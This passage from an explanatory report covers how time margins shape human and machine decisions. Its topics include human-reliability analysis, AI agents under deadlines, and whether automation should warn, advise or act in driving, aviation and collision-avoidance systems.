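Pt is calculated from the distributions of the time required and the time available (3 seconds in the driver example). An NRC illustration compares a bell curve of the time required in a confined-space scenario with a fixed limit of 60 seconds. If the curve had a mean of 45 seconds and a standard deviation of 10, people would exceed the limit in about 7% of cases.

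Analysts had often used a single figure for the time required, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. According to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a single figure can hide the risk that comes from differences among crews and plant conditions. IDHEAS requires the analyst to state those differences, which is its main advantage over HCR. It also treats stress and felt time pressure as factors that raise Pc. If a crew has ample time but feels rushed and makes a mistake, the analysis therefore counts the failure under Pc.

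The method still needs data for both distributions. Only two of the NRC's 27 tables of human-performance data cover the spread of the time required, and for many tasks an analyst has to rely on timed walkthroughs, training records and interviews. Reviewers funded by the NRC asked experts how they estimate the two times and what can go wrong. NRC staff who applied the method to the agency's standard plant models found that analysts needed more guidance on specifying the uncertainty in time. Calculating Pt is easier than estimating the distributions, and an analyst who guesses too narrow a spread can get a misleadingly low Pt.

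### US Airways 1549

An accident inquiry can go wrong if it tests what an aircraft could do but leaves out the time its pilots needed to decide. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of birds after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes an almost complete loss of thrust in both engines, after which the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, ditched on the Hudson River. Everyone on board survived.

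Investigators asked whether the captain of Flight 1549 could have returned to an airport. In the simulator, pilots who turned back immediately after losing thrust landed on a runway in 8 of 15 runs. In a run that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the bird strike and decide what to do, the aircraft did not reach the runway. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* reported that an immediate return would barely have succeeded and would have left the captain little or no time to assess the situation. According to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), Airbus said in a filing that a return was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision.

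The time available for turning back was close to zero, since even pilots who turned back immediately failed in almost half the runs. Any pilot needs some seconds to notice that both engines have failed, understand that they will not restart and choose where to go, so the time margin for turning back was negative. The river remained within reach for longer.

A single delayed run is weak evidence of when, between 0 and 35 seconds, the option stopped being available. Financial Advisor's *Crash Investigators Pan Their Casting as Villains in Sully* gives the limit as "a few seconds", which is consistent with the failures among the immediate turns. The simulator pilots also knew before each run what was about to happen, an advantage that none of the recorded delays removes.

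### Where a machine's time goes

A machine's delay is the sum of four parts. *Sensing* is the time until its sensors register the change, *computing* is the time it takes to process the readings and select an action, *communication* is the time messages spend travelling between components, and *actuation* is the time until the brake, valve or order takes effect. Actuation time includes brake lag here because the stopping distances in the braking example assumed full braking from the first instant.

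Suppose the braking system's 0.3 seconds consist of 0.10 for sensing, 0.05 for computing, 0.03 for communication and 0.12 for actuation. A processor twice as fast would save only 0.025 seconds. Moving the computation to a distant server might reduce computing time but increase communication time, and a network that is usually quick but occasionally very slow would make the total time vary more. When there is little time to spare, how often the system is late can depend on those rare delays.

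In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) study AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. They record four moments: when the screen changes, when the agent receives a picture of the change, when its decision becomes final, and when the application receives the click. The three intervals between these moments correspond to sensing, computing, and communication together with actuation. They then ran the same tasks both with the screen frozen while the agent computed and with the screen live.

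In one task, the agent had to click a notification within 4 seconds. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in every frozen trial but no live trial. It always selected the right target, but took 5.3 seconds.

In another task the agent had to click a moving balloon. When the balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, the agent met the deadline but missed every time, because it clicked where the balloon had been. The time available therefore depends on the answer as well as the situation, since an answer can become wrong before the task ends. For example, if a balloon has a radius of 20 pixels and moves at 4 pixels per second, a click aimed at its centre must land within 5 seconds, however long the balloon stays on the screen.

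Chen and Wang compared three ways of handling a balloon that moves while the model is computing. The agent could click where it originally planned, run the model again on a newer picture, or keep its decision and correct only the position just before clicking. The table gives successes in 100 trials.

| Movement | Keep the click | Run the model again | Correct the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
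| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |

At 2 pixels per second, running the model again caused an attempt that would have succeeded to fail, because the balloon moved out of reach during the second run. Correcting the position took about a thousandth of a second, while a second run could add 6.1 seconds. The correction works only if the original intention is still right. In a trading task where the signal reversed from buy to sell, the agent needed a new decision.

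Much of the delay came from outside any single run of the model. With an 8-second limit, the same model succeeded in every trial under the researchers' own control program and in none under Agent S3, a program that calls models several times for each action. Neither program succeeded with a 1-second limit. The results show where delays can arise, but they are a weaker guide to how an agent would perform in ordinary software, because the five tasks are small, the researchers built both the test and the more successful program, and the corrections were specific to each task.

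### Anytime algorithms and the value of more computation

Many programs produce no answer until they finish, so one that needs 5 seconds gives no answer in time if only 4 are available. An *anytime algorithm* has a usable answer at every moment and improves it as long as it runs, so stopping it early gives a worse answer rather than none. For example, a chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, always keeping the best move so far.

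To decide when a program should stop computing, a designer measures its *performance profile*, the expected quality of its answer after each amount of time. Suppose the quality after t seconds is 100 × (1 − exp(−t/2)) and each second of delay does 10 units of harm. The best time to stop is when quality is rising only as fast as harm, which happens after 3.2 seconds, at a quality of 80. If delay does 25 units of harm a second, the best time is 1.4 seconds, at a quality of 50. If it does 50 or more, the program should give its first answer at once.

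The profile is an average over many problems. For a particular case, a program can make the comparison that Protos, the medical program, made before each step. Eric Horvitz, and separately Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, worked out its general form around 1990. The net value of a further computation is

(expected value of the action chosen afterwards) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of the time)

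Suppose a dispatch program rates hospital A at 60 and hospital B at 50 for a patient. One more second of computing has a 20% chance of raising B's rating to 90 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 40. The program would switch to B only in the first case, gaining 30 points, so the expected gain from computing is 0.2 × 30, or 6 points. The extra second is worthwhile if the delay makes the outcome 4 points worse, but not if it makes it 8 points worse. If A were rated 95, the expected gain would be zero because neither result would change the choice.

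The method needs good estimates of what a computation might reveal, and it needs them quickly, because spending a second deciding whether to compute for another second saves no time.

### Language models in environments that keep moving

A reasoning language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces them one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its delay grows with the length of its reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take 10 seconds. Most tests wait for the model to finish, so they measure only the accuracy side of the speed-accuracy trade-off.

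*Gaia2* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent has to act at the right moment in a simulated phone. In one, the agent messages colleagues and must order a cab if nobody has answered after three minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 can reason for a shorter or longer time before it acts. On tasks without such deadlines, its success rate rose from 31.9% with minimal reasoning to 69.2% with the most. On the timed tasks, it fell from 5.2% to 0.0%.

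The researchers then repeated the timed tasks as if the models produced their text instantly. The success rate rose from 0.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with the most reasoning, and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Delay therefore caused GPT-5 to fail every task it could otherwise have completed, but both models still failed about two-thirds of the tasks or more without any delay. These models date from 2025, and their scores do not apply to their successors, which differ in speed and ability.

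The best balance between speed and output quality also depends on the task. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes in a trading simulation and in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. The researchers made the models faster by storing some of each model's numbers less precisely, which also makes the output worse.

In trading, the 14-billion-parameter model earned the most when it responded in 713 milliseconds. It earned less at full precision, when it took 1,302 milliseconds, and even less when more of its numbers were compressed and it took 623 milliseconds. The 7-billion-parameter model was faster, at 386 milliseconds, but lost money. In the game, a 3-billion-parameter model that took 195 milliseconds beat both a larger, slower model and a smaller one that took 142 milliseconds. Responding in less than 200 milliseconds brought no further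 advantage because the game accepts only about five actions a second.

The trading result comes from two shares on one day, 5 August 2024, and uses a price rule that Kang and colleagues wrote themselves, under which the price worsens steadily with delay, so the profits mean little. The more useful finding is that the fastest model did not perform best in either test. This agrees with the drift-diffusion arithmetic for people, in which the harm from extra errors outweighs the benefit of deciding faster past some point.

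### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

If neither a fast nor a slow model is good enough alone, a designer can use both. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes a cascade, in which a fast model handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model. This shortens the average decision time but can leave the dangerous cases as slow as before. Suppose the fast model takes 0.2 seconds and passes on one case in ten, and the slow model takes 5 seconds. The average is 0.7 seconds, but if only 2 seconds are available, the cascade is late on the difficult tenth of cases. It needs a rule for using the fast model's answer when the slow model has not finished, which would make the pair an anytime algorithm.

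The two models can also run side by side. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* with AgileThinker, which uses two DeepSeek models. The first reasons at length about a plan. Near the end of each game step, the second reads the latest state and whatever the first has written so far, then chooses a move.

The researchers tested it in three games that continued whether or not the agent had answered: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens so the results would not depend on the computer. Scores run from 0 to 1. When they cut the time limit from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens per step, the slow model alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and the pair from 0.90 to 0.58. When they made the games harder at a fixed time limit, the fast model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and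 the pair from 0.88 to 0.50.

Cutting the slow model off at the limit did not help. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the fast model, because it usually hadn't produced a move when it was interrupted. A reasoning model is therefore not an anytime algorithm by default (one that can give a usable answer whenever it is stopped), so something else has to supply that answer.

Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real clock, and the pair again did best in every game. In the road game it scored 0.88, against 0.24 for the fast model and 0.12 for the slow one. However, each step lasted six minutes, which is far too long for controlling a car. The ranking may still hold at shorter intervals.

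Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, later tested AgileThinker under much tighter limits and got a different result. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and allowed between 50 and 400 tokens per step in two simple games. AgileThinker earned on average only 18% of the possible reward on tasks that were not part of the training. Its two parts came from a model trained on games that pause while the model thinks, and at 50 tokens the fast part has hardly any reasoning to read. The two studies are compatible if pairing helps only when a step allows enough tokens for a useful fragment of a plan, though differences between the models could also explain the gap.

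Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model in games that did not pause while it reasoned. New observations entered its reasoning as they arrived, and the researchers gradually shortened the time per step, starting from 1,600 tokens. They compared it with a model trained on paused games and with one that had to answer within a fixed limit. The table shows how attempts ended in a road-crossing task that none of the three models had trained on. "Too late" means that a car hit the player while the model was still reasoning, and "wrong move" means that the model's move caused the failure.

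| Training | Tokens per step | Too late | Wrong move | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Paused games | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Fixed limit | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Moving games | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Moving games | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The columns match the IDHEAS distinction between insufficient time and cognitive failure. At 50 tokens, a fixed limit eliminated late responses but replaced most of them with wrong moves. The model trained in moving games had some late responses and some wrong moves, but it succeeded nearly three times as often as the model with the fixed limit. At 400 tokens, the fixed limit did slightly better, so the extra training helped only when time was short.

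The evidence comes from one small model in two grid games, and the training requires control over how fast the world moves, which is possible only in a simulation. A designer could still record late responses separately from the other kind of failure, for both people and AI systems, because faster hardware reduces only the late responses.

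## Choosing whether the machine advises, warns or acts

A designer who knows the time margin can decide whether the machine should suggest an action, warn of a danger or take the action itself. Advice and warnings leave the decision with the person, so they fail if the person responds too late or not at all. Automatic action removes that delay, but it also removes the person's chance to catch the machine's mistakes. The right choice depends on how often each option fails and how much harm its failures do.

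### A driver who has not braked

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) calculated the probability that a warning or an automatic action would prevent an accident. In their braking case, the car ahead slows sharply and a distracted driver does nothing. If a computer judges the traffic situation to be dangerous, it checks whether the driver is braking. If not, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

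A warning prevents the accident only if the computer makes both judgements correctly and the driver then responds:

P(warning prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

Automatic braking does not need the driver's response:

P(braking prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, the warning prevents 75% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Braking can never do worse than the warning on this measure, because the warning also depends on the driver's response.

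Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently. That is plausible here because the computer detects road hazards and brake-pedal pressure with different sensors. The equations also assume that braking works once it starts, so they apply only while there is still room to stop.

In the model, the time margin affects how likely the driver is to respond in time. The driver in the earlier braking example would do so in 68% of cases with 1.81 seconds available and in 8% with 0.86 seconds. Even if that driver obeyed every warning, warnings would prevent only 64% of accidents with the longer margin and about 8% with the shorter one.

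Some drivers also doubt the warning. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a man driving fast on a dark night whose car warns him of an obstacle ahead. He sees nothing and cannot tell whether the alarm is false. Drivers may therefore be least likely to respond when the machine has detected something they cannot see, which is when they most need its help.

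### The cost of braking for nothing

The computer can also report a danger when the road is safe. This happens equally often whether it warns or brakes, but a false warning annoys the driver and weakens trust in later warnings, while false braking may cause a rear-end collision. A milder error occurs when the computer fails to detect that the driver is already braking. A warning is then confusing, and automatic braking only slows the car a little more sharply than the driver intended.

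Inagaki and Sheridan discuss these consequences but do not assign costs to them. A simple extension of their model does so. Consider all the occasions on which a car approaches another and the driver is not braking, and let p be the share of them that are really dangerous. Let d be the probability that the computer detects a real danger, r the probability that the driver responds to a warning, and f the false-alarm rate on safe occasions. Finally, let k be the extra harm of false braking compared with a false warning, as a fraction of the harm of an accident. Braking does less expected harm than warning when

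p / (1 − p) > f × k / (d × (1 − r))

The probability of detecting the driver's inaction cancels out because it affects both options equally.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% and false braking does 1% as much extra harm as an accident. With the earlier values of 0.95 and 0.8, braking is better when real danger is present on more than about 1 in 1,900 occasions. The threshold is this low because 100 false brakings do only as much harm as one accident. The table shows how the threshold changes with the other assumptions.

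| Driver responds to a warning | Extra harm of false braking | Warning prevents | Braking prevents | Braking is better if danger is more common than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% of an accident | 89% | 94% | 1 in 475 |
| 80% | 1% of an accident | 75% | 94% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 30% | 1% of an accident | 28% | 94% | 1 in 6,650 |
| 80% | 10% of an accident | 75% | 94% | 1 in 190 |

The third row could describe the same driver with less time to react. If a later warning cuts the driver's chance of responding from 80% to 30%, automatic braking becomes worthwhile for dangers less than a third as common as before.

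These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on what counts as an occasion. If a computer judged the road ten times a second with a 1% false-alarm rate per judgment, it would brake unnecessarily about once every ten seconds. The false-alarm rate must therefore apply to a whole approach to another car.

The formula also leaves out how drivers react to false braking. At the threshold of 1 in 1,900, the car would brake for nothing about 20 times for every time it braked for a real danger. Many drivers would switch such a system off and lose its benefit. A designer should therefore aim for much less false braking than the formula permits.

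### Warning early and braking late

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that it leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Automatic braking avoids this problem if it can still start in time.

The designer can therefore combine an early warning with late automatic braking. The car would brake by itself only if the driver had not responded and the danger still seemed real. With the values above, drivers responding to the warning would prevent 75 of every 100 accidents, and the brakes would prevent another 19. If the extra evidence available by then removed three-quarters of the false alarms without missing any real danger, adding automatic braking to the warning would be worthwhile for dangers that arise on more than about 1 in 7,600 occasions.

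Car makers have built systems that follow this sequence. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a Japanese system that tightened the seat belt and warned the driver, then braked if the driver responded late. Its designers limited it to reducing the damage from a collision, although earlier braking might have avoided some collisions. The authorities worried that drivers would stop watching the road if the car took every safety action for them.

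Inagaki doubts that this concern applies to emergency braking. Most drivers seldom see the system work, so they have little experience on which to base trust. Relying on it would save them only a few seconds, too little time to do anything else. If it failed, they would have no time to correct the failure and could die. Adaptive cruise control is different because drivers use it daily and can relax while it keeps their distance from the car ahead.

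In an experiment that Inagaki describes, people came to depend on a system that had alerted them repeatedly. Twenty students drove with a cruise control that could brake only gently and alerted them when the car ahead slowed too sharply for it to handle. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system gave no alert in the next trial, and the students responded significantly later than before.

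This result supports the point about frequent use, but the experiment did not test emergency braking. Inagaki also assumes that reliance is a deliberate choice. A driver could become less attentive without deciding to rely on the system, so regulators would need to measure attention in cars with and without it.

### Blocking an action

Sometimes the danger comes from something the driver is about to do. In Inagaki and Sheridan's lane-change case, the driver has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind in the next lane. The computer infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is clear.

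If the lane the driver is moving into is not clear, the computer can warn the driver, or resist or ignore the driver's steering. *Overridable protection* makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by turning it harder. *Non-overridable protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while. Inagaki and Sheridan call these soft and hard protection.

The probability of preventing an accident depends on whether the driver has to cooperate. Suppose the computer detects the driver's intention to change lanes in 80% of cases and the danger in 95%. If drivers give up the lane change after 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 61% of accidents. If they give it up 90% of the times the steering wheel stiffens, this overridable protection prevents 68%. Protection that the driver can't override prevents 76%.

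The ranking reverses when the lane change was safe after all. A mistaken warning is a nuisance and a stiff wheel takes extra effort to turn, but a driver whose steering has no effect cannot change lanes. That could be disastrous if the driver was swerving around a crate the computer had not detected.

Mistakes are harder to avoid here than in the braking case. A computer can easily detect whether a driver is pressing the brake, but it has to infer what a glance in the mirror means. Inagaki and Sheridan add that engineers prefer false alarms to misses, and that no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and in how they judge risk.

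Protection does have one advantage over a warning when the computer wrongly infers that a driver wants to change lanes. A warning would sound needlessly, but the driver may not notice a stiffer wheel, because a driver who isn't changing lanes has no reason to turn it.

### What drivers accept

Drivers do not always prefer the system that prevents the most accidents. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no support in a driving simulator. Both kinds of support helped to prevent accidents, but drivers' acceptance of them depended on the situation. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) again compared warnings and automatic action in a simulator.

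In their summary of the two cases, Inagaki and Sheridan report that automatic action prevented accidents more effectively when drivers disregarded warnings. Drivers accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane change, even though it was the most effective at preventing a collision. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want.

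The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so the drivers' reluctance was not a reaction to false blocks. A real system would sometimes block a safe lane change, which would probably make it even less popular. The suggested explanation remains a conjecture, because braking and changing lanes differ in other ways that the experiments did not separate from the effect of blocking someone's intention.

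Overridable protection is a compromise. In the example above, it prevents 8 fewer accidents in every 100 than non-overridable protection, but a driver who knows better than the system can still overrule it. In Japan, the guidelines of a national project on safer vehicles require that drivers be able to override an assistance system while it is operating.

An override helps only if the person can use it correctly under pressure. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally set the computer to abandon the landing and climb. Inagaki recounts that the pilot knew which mode the computer was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. He pushed harder to descend, and the computer treated his input as a disturbance and countered it more strongly. The aircraft stalled and crashed. In an emergency like this, a system that returns control to the pilot as soon as he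 pushes hard would work better than one that requires him to remember a procedure.

### Stopping or continuing a takeoff

When an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to abort below the decision speed, V1, and continue at or above it, because the pilot must begin stopping by V1 for the aircraft to stay on the runway.

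The rule is simple, but according to Inagaki, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles. An engine failure can also resemble other problems, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike.

Hesitating before braking uses more runway at high speed. Suppose an aircraft is accelerating at 2 m/s² and can brake at 3 m/s². If the pilot hesitates for two seconds at 75 m/s, the aircraft stops 257 m further along the runway. At 40 m/s the same hesitation adds 140 m, and much more runway is left.

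Inagaki modelled the choice between pilot and computer by comparing their expected losses after an engine alert. The model includes the possibility that the alert is false, and that the pilot misunderstands the situation or cannot decide whether the alert is correct. The losses from wrong and late decisions depend on the circumstances.

Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

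A simplified example shows why the answer changes. Suppose one alert in ten is false and the computer aborts after every alert. The pilot recognises half of the false alerts but hesitates on one in five real failures. The table gives the assumed loss for each error and the resulting average loss per alert.

| Speed | Loss from a needless abort | Loss from hesitating | Average loss with the computer | Average loss with the pilot |
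|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Almost V1 | 5 | 20 | 0.50 | 3.85 |

Far below V1, the takeoff decision speed, the pilot's better judgement matters more than the computer's faster response. Near V1, hesitation accounts for most of the pilot's expected loss, so the computer does better even though it treats every false alert as real.

Inagaki's proof holds only for the model. Before transferring authority, an airline would need to know how often real pilots hesitate and how reliably a computer could identify an engine failure, which the proof does not establish. A clearer cockpit message could also help the pilot, but in an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

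Bad decisions to abort a takeoff have caused many accidents. Balachandran and Atkins, in *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, cite 97 accidents and incidents between 1960 and 2000 in which an aircraft ran off the runway after an aborted takeoff. More than 400 people died in them.

Balachandran and Atkins designed a system that monitors takeoff and takes over from the pilot only when that would prevent a loss of control or recover from one. The system leaves the pilot in charge while there is enough time and margin. They divided the possible combinations of speed and runway position into regions, including one in which the aircraft can neither stop nor continue safely. Their calculation penalizes dangerous states, needless switches of control, and keeping control when the pilot has asked for it back.

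Without the penalty for switching, a system might take control at every small increase in risk, and frequent changes of control can themselves cause errors. Inagaki describes an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

Balachandran and Atkins deliberately made dangerous states more likely under the pilot than under the automatic controller, so their simulations do not establish that the system would be safer than a real crew. They acknowledge that the opposite could be true, for instance if faulty instruments gave the controller wrong data. Their takeoff model also assumes all sensors work.

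### Who should have final authority

Automatic takeoff decisions conflict with a well-known principle of automation design. Charles Billings and David Woods, who studied how people work with automated systems, held that the human must keep final authority over the automation. A committee of the US National Research Council took a similar view of air traffic control. According to Inagaki, it recommended heavy automation for collecting and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to make most decisions.

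The most direct reason for the principle is that computers can fail because of broken hardware, faulty software or bad data. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, false sensor readings triggered automatic nose-down commands. Inagaki adds that if a computer is allowed to take control by itself, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work.

The principle also keeps authority and responsibility with the same person. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. If the law holds a driver responsible for a crash, it seems unfair to let a machine overrule that driver.

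The engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for directing an aid when they most need its help. Anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task with little or no help. He concluded that the aid may sometimes have to start by itself.

Rouse's argument is strong against systems that a person must switch on in an emergency. It is weaker against systems that act unless a person vetoes them, because stopping a machine takes less effort than instructing it. But the person still has to notice what the machine is about to do and judge whether it is wrong, and may not have time to do so.

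Laboratory experiments summarised by Inagaki give mixed evidence on whether people or the computer should choose when to automate. In one, tired people were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. In another, leaving the choice to people seemed less beneficial when their workload could rise abruptly. But in a third, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves, and in a fourth, there was a slight disadvantage when the computer chose. These experiments mostly tested how people juggle several tasks. They suggest that automatic switching helps most with sudden demands, but they do not settle who should decide in a real emergency.

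Both people and machines make errors, so the designer has to compare the two, as the braking and takeoff models do. A machine that is wrong in 1% of cases may still be the safer choice if the person would be too late in half of them. The person is the safer choice when there is ample time and the machine often misreads the situation.

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame people merely because they had full authority, if they had almost no time to respond. If so, giving a driver formal authority over a half-second decision makes the driver easier to blame without making anyone safer. It would make more sense to hold whoever designed the system and approved its use responsible for such decisions.

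Inagaki also proposes that a machine may take life-saving actions without an order if the operator approved them beforehand. The operator then exercises authority before the emergency, when there is time to think. This argument is more convincing for a trained pilot who knows when the system will intervene than for a driver who has never read the manual.

A machine can also act at once while telling the person what it is doing. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray suggested this as an extra setting on the scale of automation, between giving the person time to veto the action and informing them afterwards. The person has no time to prevent the action, but the message can reduce surprise and the risk that the person tries to counteract it. The simulator drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not take them by surprise.

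### Fighter aircraft and the ground

The US Air Force has given a level 6 system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), authority over one such emergency, when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots can fixate on a target, become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the driver's-response term in the braking model would be zero.

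Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map. If the system predicts an imminent collision, at the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. On the F-35, the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is out of danger, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

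Waiting until the last instant solves much of the problem of false braking. Low flying is normal for a fighter, and an early intervention would often interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. A pilot in control would usually have pulled up by the last instant, so a failure to do so is good evidence that something is wrong. The delay adds little risk because the computer needs almost no time to respond.

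Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and the aircraft headed for the ground. The system began to recover the aircraft, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither count is dated, so the true total may now be higher. The Air Force was still maintaining the system on F-16s in March 2026 (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

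The potential benefit is large because, according to both organisations, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when an undamaged aircraft is flown into the ground. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. That figure comes from one of the system's developers, and the counts of saves leave out needless pull-ups. Still, when a pilot is unconscious near the ground, even a much less reliable system would be better than a warning.

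### Collision advice for two crews

When an airliner is at risk of colliding with another aircraft, the collision avoidance system TCAS selects a manoeuvre, and the pilots decide whether to fly it. Inagaki explains that TCAS occasionally gives unnecessary instructions, so pilots may disregard one when they are sure it is wrong.

A crew's freedom to disregard a machine's advice is dangerous when two aircraft depend on the same plan. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with the collision-avoidance system TCAS approached each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. The systems coordinated their instructions, telling one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but so did the other, because an air traffic controller had told them to. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board both.

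The crew that followed its TCAS instruction could not make up for the crew that did the opposite. If each crew independently follows TCAS in 90% of encounters, both follow it in only 81%. When one crew keeps its height, the other's manoeuvre may still be enough to avoid a collision, but a crew that does the opposite of its instruction can cancel out the other's manoeuvre. A pilot deciding whether to disregard an instruction therefore needs to know what the other aircraft will do, as well as judge whether the instruction seems sensible.

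Automatic control of both aircraft would probably have prevented this collision, since the two TCAS instructions were compatible. But one accident is not enough to judge how often automatic control would do harm by carrying out an unnecessary instruction that a pilot would have rejected. Another remedy is to make the rule clearer, so that crews know a TCAS instruction takes priority over a controller's and do not have to choose between them in the few seconds available.

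TCAS and Auto GCAS differ partly because they are used in different circumstances. Auto GCAS has to avoid the ground, which is stationary, while TCAS has to avoid another aircraft that may also manoeuvre. A fighter pilot is also more likely than an airline crew to be unconscious, and TCAS usually leaves a trained crew enough time to respond. *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026) advocates combining TCAS with ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, to give pilots more time to prevent a collision.

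Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a system that automatically steers fighters away from other aircraft, and have combined it with Auto GCAS. They designed it to prevent mid-air crashes in training exercises, where fighters often fly close together on purpose. For airliners, a designer would have to show that automatic manoeuvres prevent more collisions than they cause, including in encounters with aircraft without the system.

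### Landing when the pilot cannot

A machine can also take over when the pilot cannot continue and the system has minutes rather than seconds to act. Garmin's Autoland, which flies a light aircraft to a suitable airport and lands it, starts when someone activates it or when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. With minutes available, the designer can allow a long wait for the pilot to respond, which reduces the risk of taking control from a pilot who is merely busy.

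SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes the first use of Autoland in a real emergency, near Denver in December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, and air traffic control could not reach the two pilots. The system chose an approach, communicated with the control tower and landed the aircraft safely. The aircraft's owner said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned. The landing therefore showed that Autoland could complete the flight with pilots available to supervise it.

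Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that this remained the only recorded activation in a real emergency. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding in one emergency. The case for installing Autoland rests more on the tests done before certification and on the fact that a passenger whose pilot is unconscious may have no other way to land.

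## Designing AI advice for people who are short of time

A machine can give a recommendation and leave the final decision to a person. Reading and checking the recommendation takes time, so advice can use up the time margin it was meant to protect. The designer has to choose whether to give advice at all, whether to give it before or after the person makes their own judgement, what to display and how much to explain.

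### Whether to advise at all

The AI's own accuracy doesn't settle whether its advice will help. For yes-or-no questions, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, break down the accuracy of an advised person as follows:

P(correct) = P(follows advice when AI is right) × P(AI is right) + P(rejects advice when AI is wrong) × P(AI is wrong)

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and a person follows 95% of its correct advice and rejects 40% of its wrong advice. The person is then right in 84% of cases, which is better than the AI alone. If time pressure lowers that 40% to 10%, the person is right in only 78% of cases, and the AI would do better alone.

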